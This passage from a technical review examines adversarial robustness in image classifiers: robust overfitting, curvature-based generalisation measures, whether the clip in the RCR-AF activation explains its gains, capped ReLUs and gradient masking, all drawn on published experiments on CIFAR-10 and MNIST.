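| Robust self-training | −11.98 | −10.47 | −1.51 |
| TRADES | −12.42 | −16.16 | +3.74 |

Robust self-training minimises a mixture of the losses on clean and perturbed images. With this method, dropout narrowed the generalisation gap by more than ten points but made the network less robust, because the fit to the training images worsened by even more. With TRADES, the gap narrowed by more than the fit worsened, so dropout made the network more robust. On SVHN, dropout raised robust accuracy with all three methods, so its effect on robustness depends on the data as well as the method.

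### Robust overfitting

In the training run by Rice and colleagues described earlier, robust test error rose by about eight points while the network kept fitting the perturbed training images. This robust overfitting begins soon after the training schedule cuts the learning rate.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, repeated the experiment with the same schedule and a ResNet-18 network. Robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 53.04% and ended at 46.35%. Between that peak and the end of training, accuracy on clean test images rose from 81.91% to 84.81%, so clean accuracy alone would have given no reason to stop early.

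This is the best evidence for controlling capacity. The network is more than flexible enough to fit the perturbed training images, and using all of that flexibility makes it less robust. A restriction that stopped the late fitting without disturbing the earlier learning could prevent the loss of almost seven points. But it would have to be chosen carefully, because according to Yang and colleagues, Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and only early stopping helped to some degree.

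The complexity of the whole function class cannot explain the decline either. The architecture and any cap on its activations are the same at the peak and at the end, so the network could compute the same set of functions at both points. Only a measure that depends on the trained weights can change during training.

Xu and Zhang propose such a measure. Their Weight-Curvature Index comes from a PAC-Bayes bound on the robust gap. Suppose one adds random noise of variance s to the weights of a layer. If the overall size of those weights is ‖W‖, the bound charges the layer two costs:

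‖W‖²/(2λs) + s · Tr(H)

The first term is large when the weights are large compared with the noise. In the second, Tr(H) is the total curvature of the training loss with respect to the layer's weights, which determines how much the noise raises that loss. More noise lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest at one noise level s, where it equals √(2/λ) · ‖W‖ · √Tr(H), with λ a constant in the bound. The index is the total of ‖W‖ · √Tr(H) over the layers. Xu and Zhang omit a third term of the original bound, arguing that it falls along with the others, so the index alone does not bound the gap.

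The index and the robust gap moved together during training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is weaker evidence than a ranking of many separately trained networks, since two quantities that both change when the learning rate is cut will move together even if neither influences the other.

Xu and Zhang also lowered the learning rate whenever the index passed a threshold. The final robust accuracy rose from 46.35% to 52.98%, but the peak rose only from 53.04% to 53.80%. The method therefore prevented most of the overfitting but offered little improvement over stopping training at the peak. Thresholds from 10 to 100 worked about equally well, which suggests that the smaller learning rate may matter more than the exact value of the index.

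Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation that does not rely on the size of the class. They consider how much the trained network's loss would change if one training example were replaced. If it would change very little, the network cannot depend heavily on particular examples, and its gap must be small. One term in their bound for convex losses is proportional to the attacker's budget and to the sum of the learning rates so far. This term grows with every training step, and a larger training set doesn't reduce it. This fits the success of early stopping, although real networks do not have convex losses. In their experiments, the robust gap also grew with the budget and was already large at 2/255.

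### Why robustness needs capacity

A network with too little capacity can fail to become robust at all. Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST networks of increasing size. The smallest could learn to classify clean digits, but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD-perturbed ones. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider lowered the average loss on perturbed training images from 1.11 to about 0.02. Robust accuracy on test images rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%, so little of the improvement in fit carried over to new images.

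Parameter count would have wrongly predicted that the larger of two MNIST networks compared by Yang and colleagues was less robust. With TRADES at its strongest setting, the larger network had higher robust accuracy (98.73% against 93.68%), although its robust gap was slightly wider (0.80 points against 0.37). With ordinary adversarial training, it had both higher robust accuracy and a smaller gap. Kim and colleagues similarly found that, among networks with similar losses on perturbed training images, those with more parameters tended to have smaller robust gaps (τ = −0.23).

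Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant mentioned earlier, gives a theoretical reason why small networks struggle. It makes three assumptions about a class of functions and n training examples with d input values each:

1. The functions have p parameters of moderate size, and a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the output.
2. The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.
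3. The labels, which lie between −1 and 1, contain noise. Their average variance for a given input is σ², which is greater than zero.

Then, with high probability, every function f in the class whose average squared training error is at most σ² − u, for some u > 0, satisfies

Lipschitz constant of f ≥ (constant) · u · √(nd/p)

apart from logarithmic factors. The inequality follows from the limit on Rademacher complexity described earlier, because a function that pushes the training error below the noise level has to match part of the random noise in the labels.

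For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 and a network with 11 million parameters, roughly the size of ResNet-18, √(nd/p) is about 3.7. With 100 times fewer parameters, it is about 37. The law also covers networks with capped activations. A cap doesn't change n, d or p, so it can't help a small network fit noisy labels smoothly.

The law gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so it does not imply that large networks are robust, and ordinary training produces large networks that are very steep. The law also does not apply to a network that does not fully fit the noise, so early stopping may avoid some of the steepness that a complete fit would require. However, the theorem uses squared loss and Euclidean distances, which differ from the usual CIFAR-10 setting.

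### Fitting the training data and carrying the fit over

Wang and colleagues split up robust risk in a way that shows where each piece of evidence belongs. On average over training samples, the robust risk of a trained network is at most the sum of three parts:

- the lowest robust risk that any network in the class can reach
- the optimisation gap, which is how far training falls short of the best possible fit to the perturbed training images
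- the robust generalisation gap

Rademacher bounds, the rankings by Kim and colleagues, and the Weight-Curvature Index concern the third part. So does robust overfitting, because the fit to the training images keeps improving while robust test accuracy declines. The law of robustness and the failure of the smallest MNIST networks concern the first part, because they show what a restricted class cannot do. The wider CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fit the training data better, and that fit depends on the first two parts.

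A restriction that narrows the robust gap can also lower robust accuracy. In the extreme case, Xiao and colleagues' network had a robust gap of zero and misclassified every perturbed image. Wang and colleagues found a milder case when they altered CIFAR-100 images to undermine adversarial training. Stronger alterations both narrowed the robust gap and lowered robust accuracy.

For a typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, most of the robust test error comes from the gap between robust training and test error. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the robust test error was 56.49%, of which 6.55 points were training error and 49.94 were gap. Clipping could therefore improve robust accuracy far more by narrowing the gap than by improving the fit. It raises robust accuracy only if it reduces the gap by more than it increases the robust training error.

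## Did clipping cause the robustness gains reported for RCR-AF?

Clipping probably did not cause the robustness gains reported for RCR-AF, although nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question. Without its clip, RCR-AF is an ordinary softplus curve, and unclipped softplus has outperformed ReLU under adversarial attack. Yu and colleagues varied only α, which changes both the clip and how sharply the curve bends, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

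### The two experiments

RCR-AF clips its input x to the range from −γ/α to γ/α and then applies softplus, (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx)). A larger α sharpens the bend in the softplus curve, bringing the curve closer to ReLU.

Yu and colleagues compared RCR-AF with ReLU, GELU and Swish in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. GELU and Swish are smooth functions that resemble ReLU but dip slightly below zero for negative inputs.

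| Activation | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | AutoAttack accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| RCR-AF at its best α | 96.50% (α = 43) | 51.96% (α = 36) |
| ReLU | 95.98% | 49.82% |
| GELU | 95.77% | 49.36% |
| Swish | 94.99% | 47.45% or 49.36% |

(The paper gives both figures for Swish under AutoAttack, one in the text and one in a caption.)

For the clean results, Yu and colleagues tried values of α from 5 to 100 and kept the best of three training runs for each. For the adversarial results, they tried α from 5 to 50 with one run per value, but reported the best of three runs for the other activation functions. Each adversarial run took about 28 hours on their single graphics card. They list keeping γ fixed as a limitation.

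Comparing single runs with the best of three puts RCR-AF at a disadvantage. But Yu and colleagues mention no separate validation images, so they appear to have picked the best α from the test results, which favours RCR-AF. If they tried 20 values of α and all were equally good, the best of 20 single runs would beat the best of three by about one standard deviation on average. Luck would then explain a lead of 2.14 points only if runs typically varied by about two points. That much variation is unlikely, because three networks with different activation functions came within 0.3 points of one another in the group's later experiments. Some of the gain over ReLU is therefore probably real.

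### What the clip did

Yu and colleagues appear to have chosen γ to avoid numerical overflow. Their value, 66.7228, is exactly 22 less than 88.7228, the natural logarithm of the largest finite 32-bit floating-point number. They write the unclipped curve as (1/α) ln(1 + e^(−αx)) + x, where e^(−αx) overflows if −αx exceeds 88.7228. Without the clip, the formula as written would return infinity at α = 36 for inputs below −2.46.

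Only the clip's upper limit noticeably changes the network's outputs. At α = 36, clipping on the negative side begins at −1.85, where softplus is already below 10⁻³⁰.

The table shows how α changes both clipping and curvature. The third column applies if the inputs to the activation function follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column gives the curvature, measured as the largest absolute value of the second derivative. For softplus, this is α/4.

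| α | Clipping range | Inputs outside the range | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±13.3 | practically none | 1.25 |
| 20 | ±3.34 | 0.09% | 5 |
| 36 | ±1.85 | 6.4% | 9 |
| 43 | ±1.55 | 12% | 10.75 |
| 50 | ±1.33 | 18% | 12.5 |
| 100 | ±0.67 | 50% | 25 |

At α = 36, where RCR-AF did best under attack, half of the 6.4% of inputs are negative, and the clip hardly affects them. Capping the other 3.2% lowers the average output by about 3% and the typical length of a layer's output vector by about 6%. Batch normalisation in the next layer would largely undo this overall shrinkage.

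These percentages are only a rough guide. Batch normalisation rescales values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but it then applies a learned scale and shift, and a ResNet adds signals from earlier layers before some of its activation functions. Both can change the standard deviation of the inputs. If it were 2, about 35% of inputs would fall outside the range at α = 36, compared with 0.02% if it were 0.5. Yu and colleagues did not report how many inputs their networks clipped.

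Clean accuracy rose markedly between α = 5 and α = 20. Under the bell-curve assumption, clipping affects fewer than one input in a thousand throughout that range, while the curvature quadruples. The increased curvature is therefore a much more likely cause of the rise than clipping.

Clean accuracy fell when α rose above 50. Yu and colleagues suspect that a very large α restricts the network too much and makes it underfit. Clipping could have this effect, since it affects half of all inputs at α = 100, but the curvature is also highest there. Their complexity bound keeps falling as α rises, so even if its proof were sound, it could not be used to find the best α.

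The paper reports only test accuracy for both experiments, so readers cannot tell whether the networks underfitted or how large the generalisation gap was. The extra 2.14 points under AutoAttack could come from a smaller robust generalisation gap, as the complexity argument requires, or from a better fit to the perturbed training images.

### Similar gains without a clip

In their March 2026 paper on curvature, Yu and colleagues tested three related activation functions, none of which has a clip in its formula. The simplest is softplus. Multiplying its derivative by x gives x/(1 + e^(−αx)), which is Swish with an adjustable α. Doing the same to Swish gives the third function, which has a more complicated bend. The three functions have curvatures of α/4, α/2 and α respectively, so the same curvature corresponds to a different α in each.

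For each function, they trained a ResNet-18 at every whole value of α from 1 to 50. They used DAJAT, an adversarial training method that relies on data augmentation, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The three sets of results follow different curves when plotted against α, but nearly coincide when plotted against curvature, up to a curvature of about 15. Robust accuracy is highest at curvatures between 4 and 10. RCR-AF reaches its highest robust accuracy at α = 36, where its curvature is 9.

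| Activation | Curvature | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Adjustable Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Third function, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

Softplus, which does not clip activations, beat ReLU by 3.2 points here, compared with 2.14 for RCR-AF in 2025. The training methods differ, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but a gain of this size is evidently possible without clipping.

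The code may still have included the clip, since neither paper links to code and the 2026 paper cites the RCR-AF paper as the source of its functions. Even then, clipping probably wouldn't explain the gains. If γ were still 66.7, the three networks with a curvature of 7 would have clipped at about ±2.4, ±4.8 and ±9.5. Their robust accuracies differ by only 0.3 points, although the clipping range varies by a factor of four.

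Each setting had only one run, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two settings means little. The overall trend is more reliable because it appears across many neighbouring values of α. Yu and colleagues found the same peak between 4 and 10 with two other training methods, with a wider network, and on CIFAR-100.

Robust accuracy can rise and then fall as α increases, even without clipping. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, an independent study that predates RCR-AF, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD and unclipped softplus at nine values of α from 1 to 100. Over three runs, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about 44% at α = 1, peaked above 49% and fell again at large α, while ReLU reached about 48%.

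Dai and colleagues also trained α along with the weights. Softplus then reached 49.28% on ResNet-18, against 48.46% for ReLU, and 52.74% on a wider network, against 51.95%. With six million additional synthetic training images, its lead grew to 3.1 points on ResNet-18 and 1.7 on the wider network. Without those images, the learned values of α were 27.34 and 39.77, which correspond to curvatures of 6.8 and 9.9. Both curvatures lie in the range that Yu and colleagues later recommended, though training adjusted α to lower the training loss, not to raise robust accuracy on new images.

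On ResNet-18 without extra data, unclipped softplus gained 0.8 points in one study and 3.2 in another. RCR-AF's gain of 2.14 points lies between them. If the gain from the bend under the RCR-AF training method were close to 0.8 points, the clip might have contributed the rest.

### Do large outputs do harm?

Dai and colleagues tested two other functions that provide evidence about the effect of the cap itself. One is ReBLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and x + α(√(x² + 1) − 1) for positive ones. When α is above zero, its outputs grow faster than ReLU's, whereas a cap limits them. When Dai and colleagues fixed α at different values, robust accuracy rose with α, so larger outputs did not make the networks easier to fool. The benefit was small, and with a learned α on ResNet-18 it disappeared unless they added the synthetic images.

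The other function, PReLU+, multiplies ReLU's positive outputs by an adjustable factor. A ReLU network with rescaled weights can compute anything that a PReLU+ network can, so PReLU+ adds no capacity. But the wider network reached 45.05% robust accuracy with PReLU+ and 51.95% with ReLU, though the difference shrank to 0.14 points with the synthetic images. Dai and colleagues attribute such differences to optimisation, that is, to which of the available functions training finds.

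Changing the activation function can therefore move robust accuracy by almost seven points without changing what the network can compute. This is a problem for inferring lower complexity from higher robust accuracy, as Yu and colleagues did in 2025.

### The loss-sharpness explanation

In 2026, Yu and colleagues explained the effect of curvature through the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change. They start with a network that has one hidden layer, a single output f and the squared loss ½(f − y)², where y is the target. Take a weight that connects the input value x to a hidden unit, and let z be the unit's total input and v its outgoing weight. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the first weight is

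(v σ′(z) x)² + (f − y) v σ″(z) x²

The first term depends on the slope of the activation function, σ′, and the second on its curvature, σ″, multiplied by the prediction error. Errors stay large for much of adversarial training, so a large σ″ can make the loss sharper. Earlier work associates sharp minima with poor generalisation. Yu and colleagues extend the formula to deeper networks, where the activation curvature of all later layers contributes.

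They then measured the root mean square of these second derivatives over all the weights of trained ResNet-18 networks. It was lowest at curvatures between 4 and 10, where robust accuracy was best, and higher on both sides. They suggest that a very low curvature also makes the network nearly linear, so it cannot learn complicated patterns. Clean accuracy did fall at curvatures below about 4.

The match between the two ranges suggests a link, but the measurements come from networks with ordinary training, so they do not show that the adversarially trained networks with the best robust accuracy had flatter losses. The derivation covers fully connected networks with squared loss, not the convolutional classifiers in the experiments. Yu and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

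The formula gives a reason for the loss to become sharper as curvature rises, but not when curvature falls below 4. For ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the corner, so the formula's second term vanishes for practically every input. Yu and colleagues nevertheless attribute ReLU's lower robust accuracy to its infinite curvature.

Peak curvature is also a poor guide to the typical size of σ″. The slope of softplus always rises from 0 to 1, so increasing α makes the bend narrower as well as sharper. At α = 36, σ″ exceeds half its peak value only in an interval about 0.1 wide, which contains about 4% of inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

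Flatness was also an inconsistent predictor of the robust gap in the large comparison by Kim and colleagues.

### Low curvature narrows the gap

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) reports the robust gap, which both papers on RCR-AF and its relatives leave out. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and tested it with twenty-step PGD. The table shows their results for adjustable Swish at the end of training.

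| Curvature | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 |
| 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.05 |
| 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.08 |
| 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.57 |

From the lowest curvature to the highest, robust training accuracy rose by 42 points and robust test accuracy by more than five, so the robust gap grew by almost 37 points. The network with the best robust accuracy also had the largest gap. Its curvature of 5 is within the range that Yu and colleagues recommend.

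This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such curvatures help by improving robust generalisation. In these networks, a sharper bend improved the fit to the perturbed training images by more than it widened the generalisation gap. If RCR-AF's bend worked in the same way, its gain came from greater effective flexibility, whereas the complexity argument attributes gains to reduced flexibility. The comparison is limited because these networks trained to the end without the weight averaging used for RCR-AF, and PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

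The main benefit of low curvature was protection against robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, Swish ended training with a robust accuracy of 24.29%, compared with 18.81% for ReLU. When Singla and colleagues picked the best checkpoint with a validation set, the two were almost equal, at 25.82% for Swish and 25.91% for ReLU. On CIFAR-10, ReLU's best checkpoint was 1.65 points better than Swish's.

Singla and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more robustness from low curvature, meaning that the network's score bends little as the input, rather than the weights, changes. Suppose the score must rise by 1 to flip the decision and its slope at the input is 1. If the score is a straight line, the attacker must move the input by 1. If it curves upwards with a second derivative of at most 4, the guaranteed minimum distance falls to 0.5. Their trained networks did have more input curvature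 when the activation function bent more sharply. But the calculation holds fixed both the slope and the rise needed to flip the decision. Changing the activation function also changes these, which may be why lower curvature did not raise the best robust accuracy.

### Where the studies disagree

Researchers had earlier attributed robustness gains on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, to smoothness itself. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They proposed that this jump gives poor gradients both for finding adversarial examples and for updating the weights, so a smooth replacement would strengthen adversarial training.

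Smoothness alone is not enough to outperform ReLU on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, softplus at α = 1, which is smooth, did about four points worse than ReLU. A small robust gap does not require smoothness either. Singla and colleagues tested a leaky ReLU, which has a corner at zero but multiplies negative inputs by a constant instead of setting them to zero. With a constant of 0.5, the robust gap was 4 points, compared with 33 for ordinary ReLU, and robust test accuracy was less than one point below ordinary ReLU's.

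The studies also disagree about the best curvature. For adjustable Swish with a fixed α, Dai and colleagues seem to have found the highest robust accuracy at an α of about 5, which gives a curvature of 2.5. That is below the range of 4 to 10 that Yu and colleagues found for the same function. The differences in robust accuracy near the peak are small, and the studies trained their networks differently, so the best range may depend on the training method.

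Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about alternatives to ReLU in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*. They compared ReLU with ten other activation functions on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, using three versions of the training attack and two learning-rate schedules. Most of the ten could beat ReLU on clean or robust accuracy, but usually not both, so the researchers recommend ReLU. An exception was CeLU, a smooth function that beat ReLU on both when the training attack used many steps.

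This result conflicts less with the softplus experiments than it seems. Dang and colleagues tested softplus only at α = 1, a curvature of 0.25, where Dai and colleagues also found it worse than ReLU. Dang and colleagues used FGSM, a one-step attack, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the test images, about three times the attacker's budget per pixel. Such noise can disrupt a perturbation the attacker has already calculated, so the test may overstate robustness.

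One of their ten functions was HardTanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. HardTanh differs from ReLU both by having an upper cap and by letting negative values through, so comparing the two does not test RCR-AF's clip.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could isolate the effect of clipping by training networks with and without the clip at the same α. At α = 36, both versions have a curvature of 9 and the same shape near zero, so any consistent difference would come from the clip. The version without the clip needs the softplus form and an implementation that avoids overflow, because the original formula fails for large negative inputs. Three runs of each version would take about a week on the graphics card that Yu and colleagues used.

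Varying γ at the same α would then show how the effect depends on the cap. With α = 36, γ values of 18, 36, 72 and 144 set the cap at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and leave the curvature at 9. If inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the share above the cap would fall from 31% at the lowest cap to 0.003% at the highest. Three runs at each value would take another two weeks. Researchers should choose the best setting on validation images and use AutoAttack only for the final test.

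They would also need to report the share of units that reach the cap, and robust accuracy on training and test images, measured with the same attack at the same point in training. If the clip raises robust accuracy and narrows the gap between training and test, the result would support the complexity argument, at least for this network. If the two versions perform equally well, the bend is the likely source of RCR-AF's gain. The clip could also raise robust accuracy without narrowing the gap, for example by improving the fit to perturbed training images, which the complexity argument would not explain.

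## Do capped activations withstand strong attacks?

Capping ReLU outputs does little against strong attacks in the tests that isolate the cap's effect. It helps much more against weaker attacks, but at least part of that gain comes from gradient masking. Units at their cap have zero slope, so an attack that follows the gradient can stall there.

### Stopping a perturbation from growing

The case for a cap starts from the idea that a small change to an image grows as it passes through a network, up to eightfold in the earlier three-layer example. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to stop this growth with the bounded ReLU, which is a ReLU capped at a value t. They compare two bounds on how much a perturbation Δx can change a network's output F(x). For ordinary ReLUs,

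‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ M‖Δx‖

where M is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For bounded ReLUs,

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖1‖

where **1** is a list of ones, one for each output. The second bound holds because every output lies between 0 and t, so none can change by more than t. With ten outputs, t = 1 and Euclidean length, the limit is √10, or about 3.2.

Zantedeschi and colleagues count it as an advantage that this limit does not depend on the weights. But it does not depend on Δx either, so it is the same for two nearly identical images as for a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7. A useful classifier has to give the 3 and the 7 different answers. The limit must therefore allow the decision to change, even between nearly identical images. If two outputs move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the decision flips, although each output has moved by only a fifth of what a cap of 1 allows.

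The networks in the paper also end in a softmax layer, which turns the scores into probabilities and has no cap. Because the probabilities add up to 1, any two outputs are at most √2, or about 1.4, apart. This limit holds for every softmax classifier and is already tighter than 3.2. If F instead stands for the last capped layer, the weights after that layer multiply the bound, so it depends on the weights again.

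In *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2024) compared each layer's outputs for clean and perturbed images in networks with three hidden layers trained on MNIST, and found much smaller differences with low caps. However, a cap of 0.01 also keeps each unit's outputs for different digits within 0.01 of each other. A low cap therefore helps only if it shrinks the change caused by an attack more than it shrinks the difference between classes, and the paper does not compare the two.

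### Early tests of the cap

The bounded ReLU had mixed results against FGSM, the one-step attack. Zantedeschi and colleagues tested it on MNIST, letting the attack change each pixel by up to 0.1. The bounded ReLU raised the accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 73.88% to 87.74%. It lowered the accuracy of a residual network, which has a shortcut that carries signals past some layers, from 61.88% to 58.51%. If the cap reliably stopped perturbations from growing, it should have helped both networks.

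Their full defence also trains the network on images with added Gaussian noise. With this training, the cap lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 to 4.3 points under all five attacks they prepared on another network. On MNIST, the loss gradient was on average about three times as long with the cap as without it (0.0753 against 0.0244), so the cap did not make the noise-trained network smoother.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already tested a cap of 6 on ImageNet. It attacked networks trained on one-step adversarial examples, using an iterative method that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

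| Budget | ReLU | ReLU capped at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| 2/255 | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| 4/255 | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 16/255 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Capping activations raised accuracy by almost ten points at the smallest attack budget but barely raised it at the largest. Under the one-step attack used in training, the cap lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

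The same experiment included three functions that rise to a maximum and then fall. Their largest outputs were about 16, 5 and 1.6, and they reached accuracies of 39.9%, 36.2% and 47.0% at a budget of 2/255. Tanh, an S-shaped curve whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, reached 35.8%. Accuracy therefore did not rise steadily as the largest output fell.

### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

The clearest test of the cap alone comes from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a given target class, by minimising

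‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(highest other score − target score, 0)

where x′ is the perturbed image. The first term keeps the change small, and the second is positive until the target class has the highest score. The attack searches for the value of c that gives the shortest successful change.

They trained networks with and without the cap, and with and without Gaussian noise, then attacked the first 1,000 test images with randomly chosen target classes. The table shows the average ℓ2 length of the changes the attack needed.

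| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| ReLU capped at 1 | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| ReLU, trained with noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| ReLU capped at 1, trained with noise | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The attack succeeded every time. Without noise, the cap increased the size of the change the attack needed by 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. With noise, it reduced the size by 3% on MNIST and increased it by less than 2% on CIFAR-10. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs, which the paper does not report, or from the attack's search, which gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that would succeed.

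Carlini and Wagner could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description. They also did not combine the cap with adversarial training, so their result does not rule out a benefit from using the two together.

### How gradient masking works

A cap can look much better under FGSM or PGD, because these attacks depend on the gradient of the loss. For a network with two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, that gradient is

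(1 − p) × gradient of (wrong score − right score)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. The attack fails if either factor vanishes.

The second factor can vanish where activation functions are flat. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights and its units' slopes. A unit at its cap has slope zero, as does a ReLU with a negative input. If every path runs through such a unit, the gradient is exactly zero and FGSM returns the image unchanged.

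Suppose a unit outputs min(max(100x, 0), 1) for a single input x, and the network chooses class A if the output is above 0.5. At x = 0.02, the unit is at its cap, so the gradient is zero. But lowering x by 0.016, about half the usual budget of 8/255, reduces the output to 0.4 and flips the decision. At x = 0.5, the gradient is also zero, but no change within the budget can flip the decision. A zero gradient can therefore make the network appear robust at an input where it is not.

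Masking leaves the harmful perturbations in place, so an attacker can find them by another method. Some researchers still treat it as a form of protection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection systems, credits masking for the "superior robustness" of ReLU.

### Saturated networks

*Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) showed how misleading this effect can be. Nayebi and Ganguli had proposed a training penalty that pushes hidden units into the flat parts of their activation functions, which for a sigmoid are where the output is close to 0 or 1. Brendel and Bethge trained small networks with this penalty and attacked them with FGSM, first in the ordinary way and then with a more stable calculation of the gradient.

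| Saturated network | Clean images | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Without the penalty, ordinary FGSM reduced accuracy to 2.5% for the sigmoid network and 0.2% for the ReLU network. In the saturated sigmoid network, the computed gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so the attack did not change them. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

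To get usable gradients, Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep while calculating the attack. This hardly changed the units' outputs but kept the slopes large enough for the computer to represent. They then tested the resulting images on the original network. In the ReLU network, the problem was in the softmax layer, and shrinking the scores solved it. They did not have the earlier paper's code, so they could not confirm that its networks failed for the same reason.

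Greater numerical precision can recover the tiny positive slope of a saturated sigmoid, but it does not help with a capped ReLU, whose slope above the cap is exactly zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a method that an attacker can use instead. The attacker runs the network normally to get its outputs, but calculates the gradient using a similar function with useful slopes, such as a version of the capped ReLU that rises gently above the cap.

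### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. They list five signs that a network may be masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do more damage than attacks with access.
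- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each sign suggests that the attack's search failed, because a competent attack would not produce it. With no limit on the size of the change, for example, an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, so the attack should always succeed.

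Networks that mask their gradients don't always show all of these signs. In Carlos Gomes's *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, one CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples had 77% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD and AutoAttack. PGD with no limit on perturbation size also reduced its accuracy to 0%, so that check alone would not have revealed the problem. Gomes therefore suggests treating a large difference in accuracy between one-step and stronger attacks as a further sign.

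### A cap of 0.01 on MNIST

Sooksatra and colleagues report the largest gains from capping. They trained MNIST networks with hidden layers of 392 and 196 units and capped only the second layer. They then trained some of the networks for ten more rounds on adversarial examples. The FGSM and PGD attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.1, and the Carlini–Wagner attack had no limit on the size of its changes.

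| Training | Cap | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 98.49% | 41.77% | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | 1 | 98.46% | 41.24% | 7.45% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 98.06% | 68.04% | 39.79% | 5.56% |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 97.88% | 92.37% | 89.61% | 8.07% |
| With PGD | none | 98.67% | 91.85% | 86.74% | 0.10% |
| With PGD | 1 | 98.49% | 93.32% | 87.09% | 0.11% |
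| With PGD | 0.1 | 98.09% | 92.64% | 92.85% | 3.62% |
| With PGD | 0.01 | 96.55% | 89.21% | 95.43% | 8.00% |

A cap of 1 made little difference, but a cap of 0.01 raised accuracy under PGD from 9.47% to 89.61% without adversarial training. It lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. If this gain were real, a small change to one layer would protect the network better than adversarial training did.

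Two of the warning signs appear at low caps. With PGD training and a cap of 0.01, the network classified 95.43% of images correctly under PGD but only 89.21% under FGSM, so the iterative attack did less damage than the one-step attack. PGD also did less damage than FGSM at a cap of 0.1, though by only 0.2 points, and in the network trained with FGSM and a cap of 0.01.

The attack settings help explain this. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could use the full budget of 0.1 only if it moved a pixel in the same direction at every step. If the gradient vanished after four steps, PGD would stop after changing each pixel by at most 0.04. FGSM makes the whole change in one step, so it can jump across a flat region.

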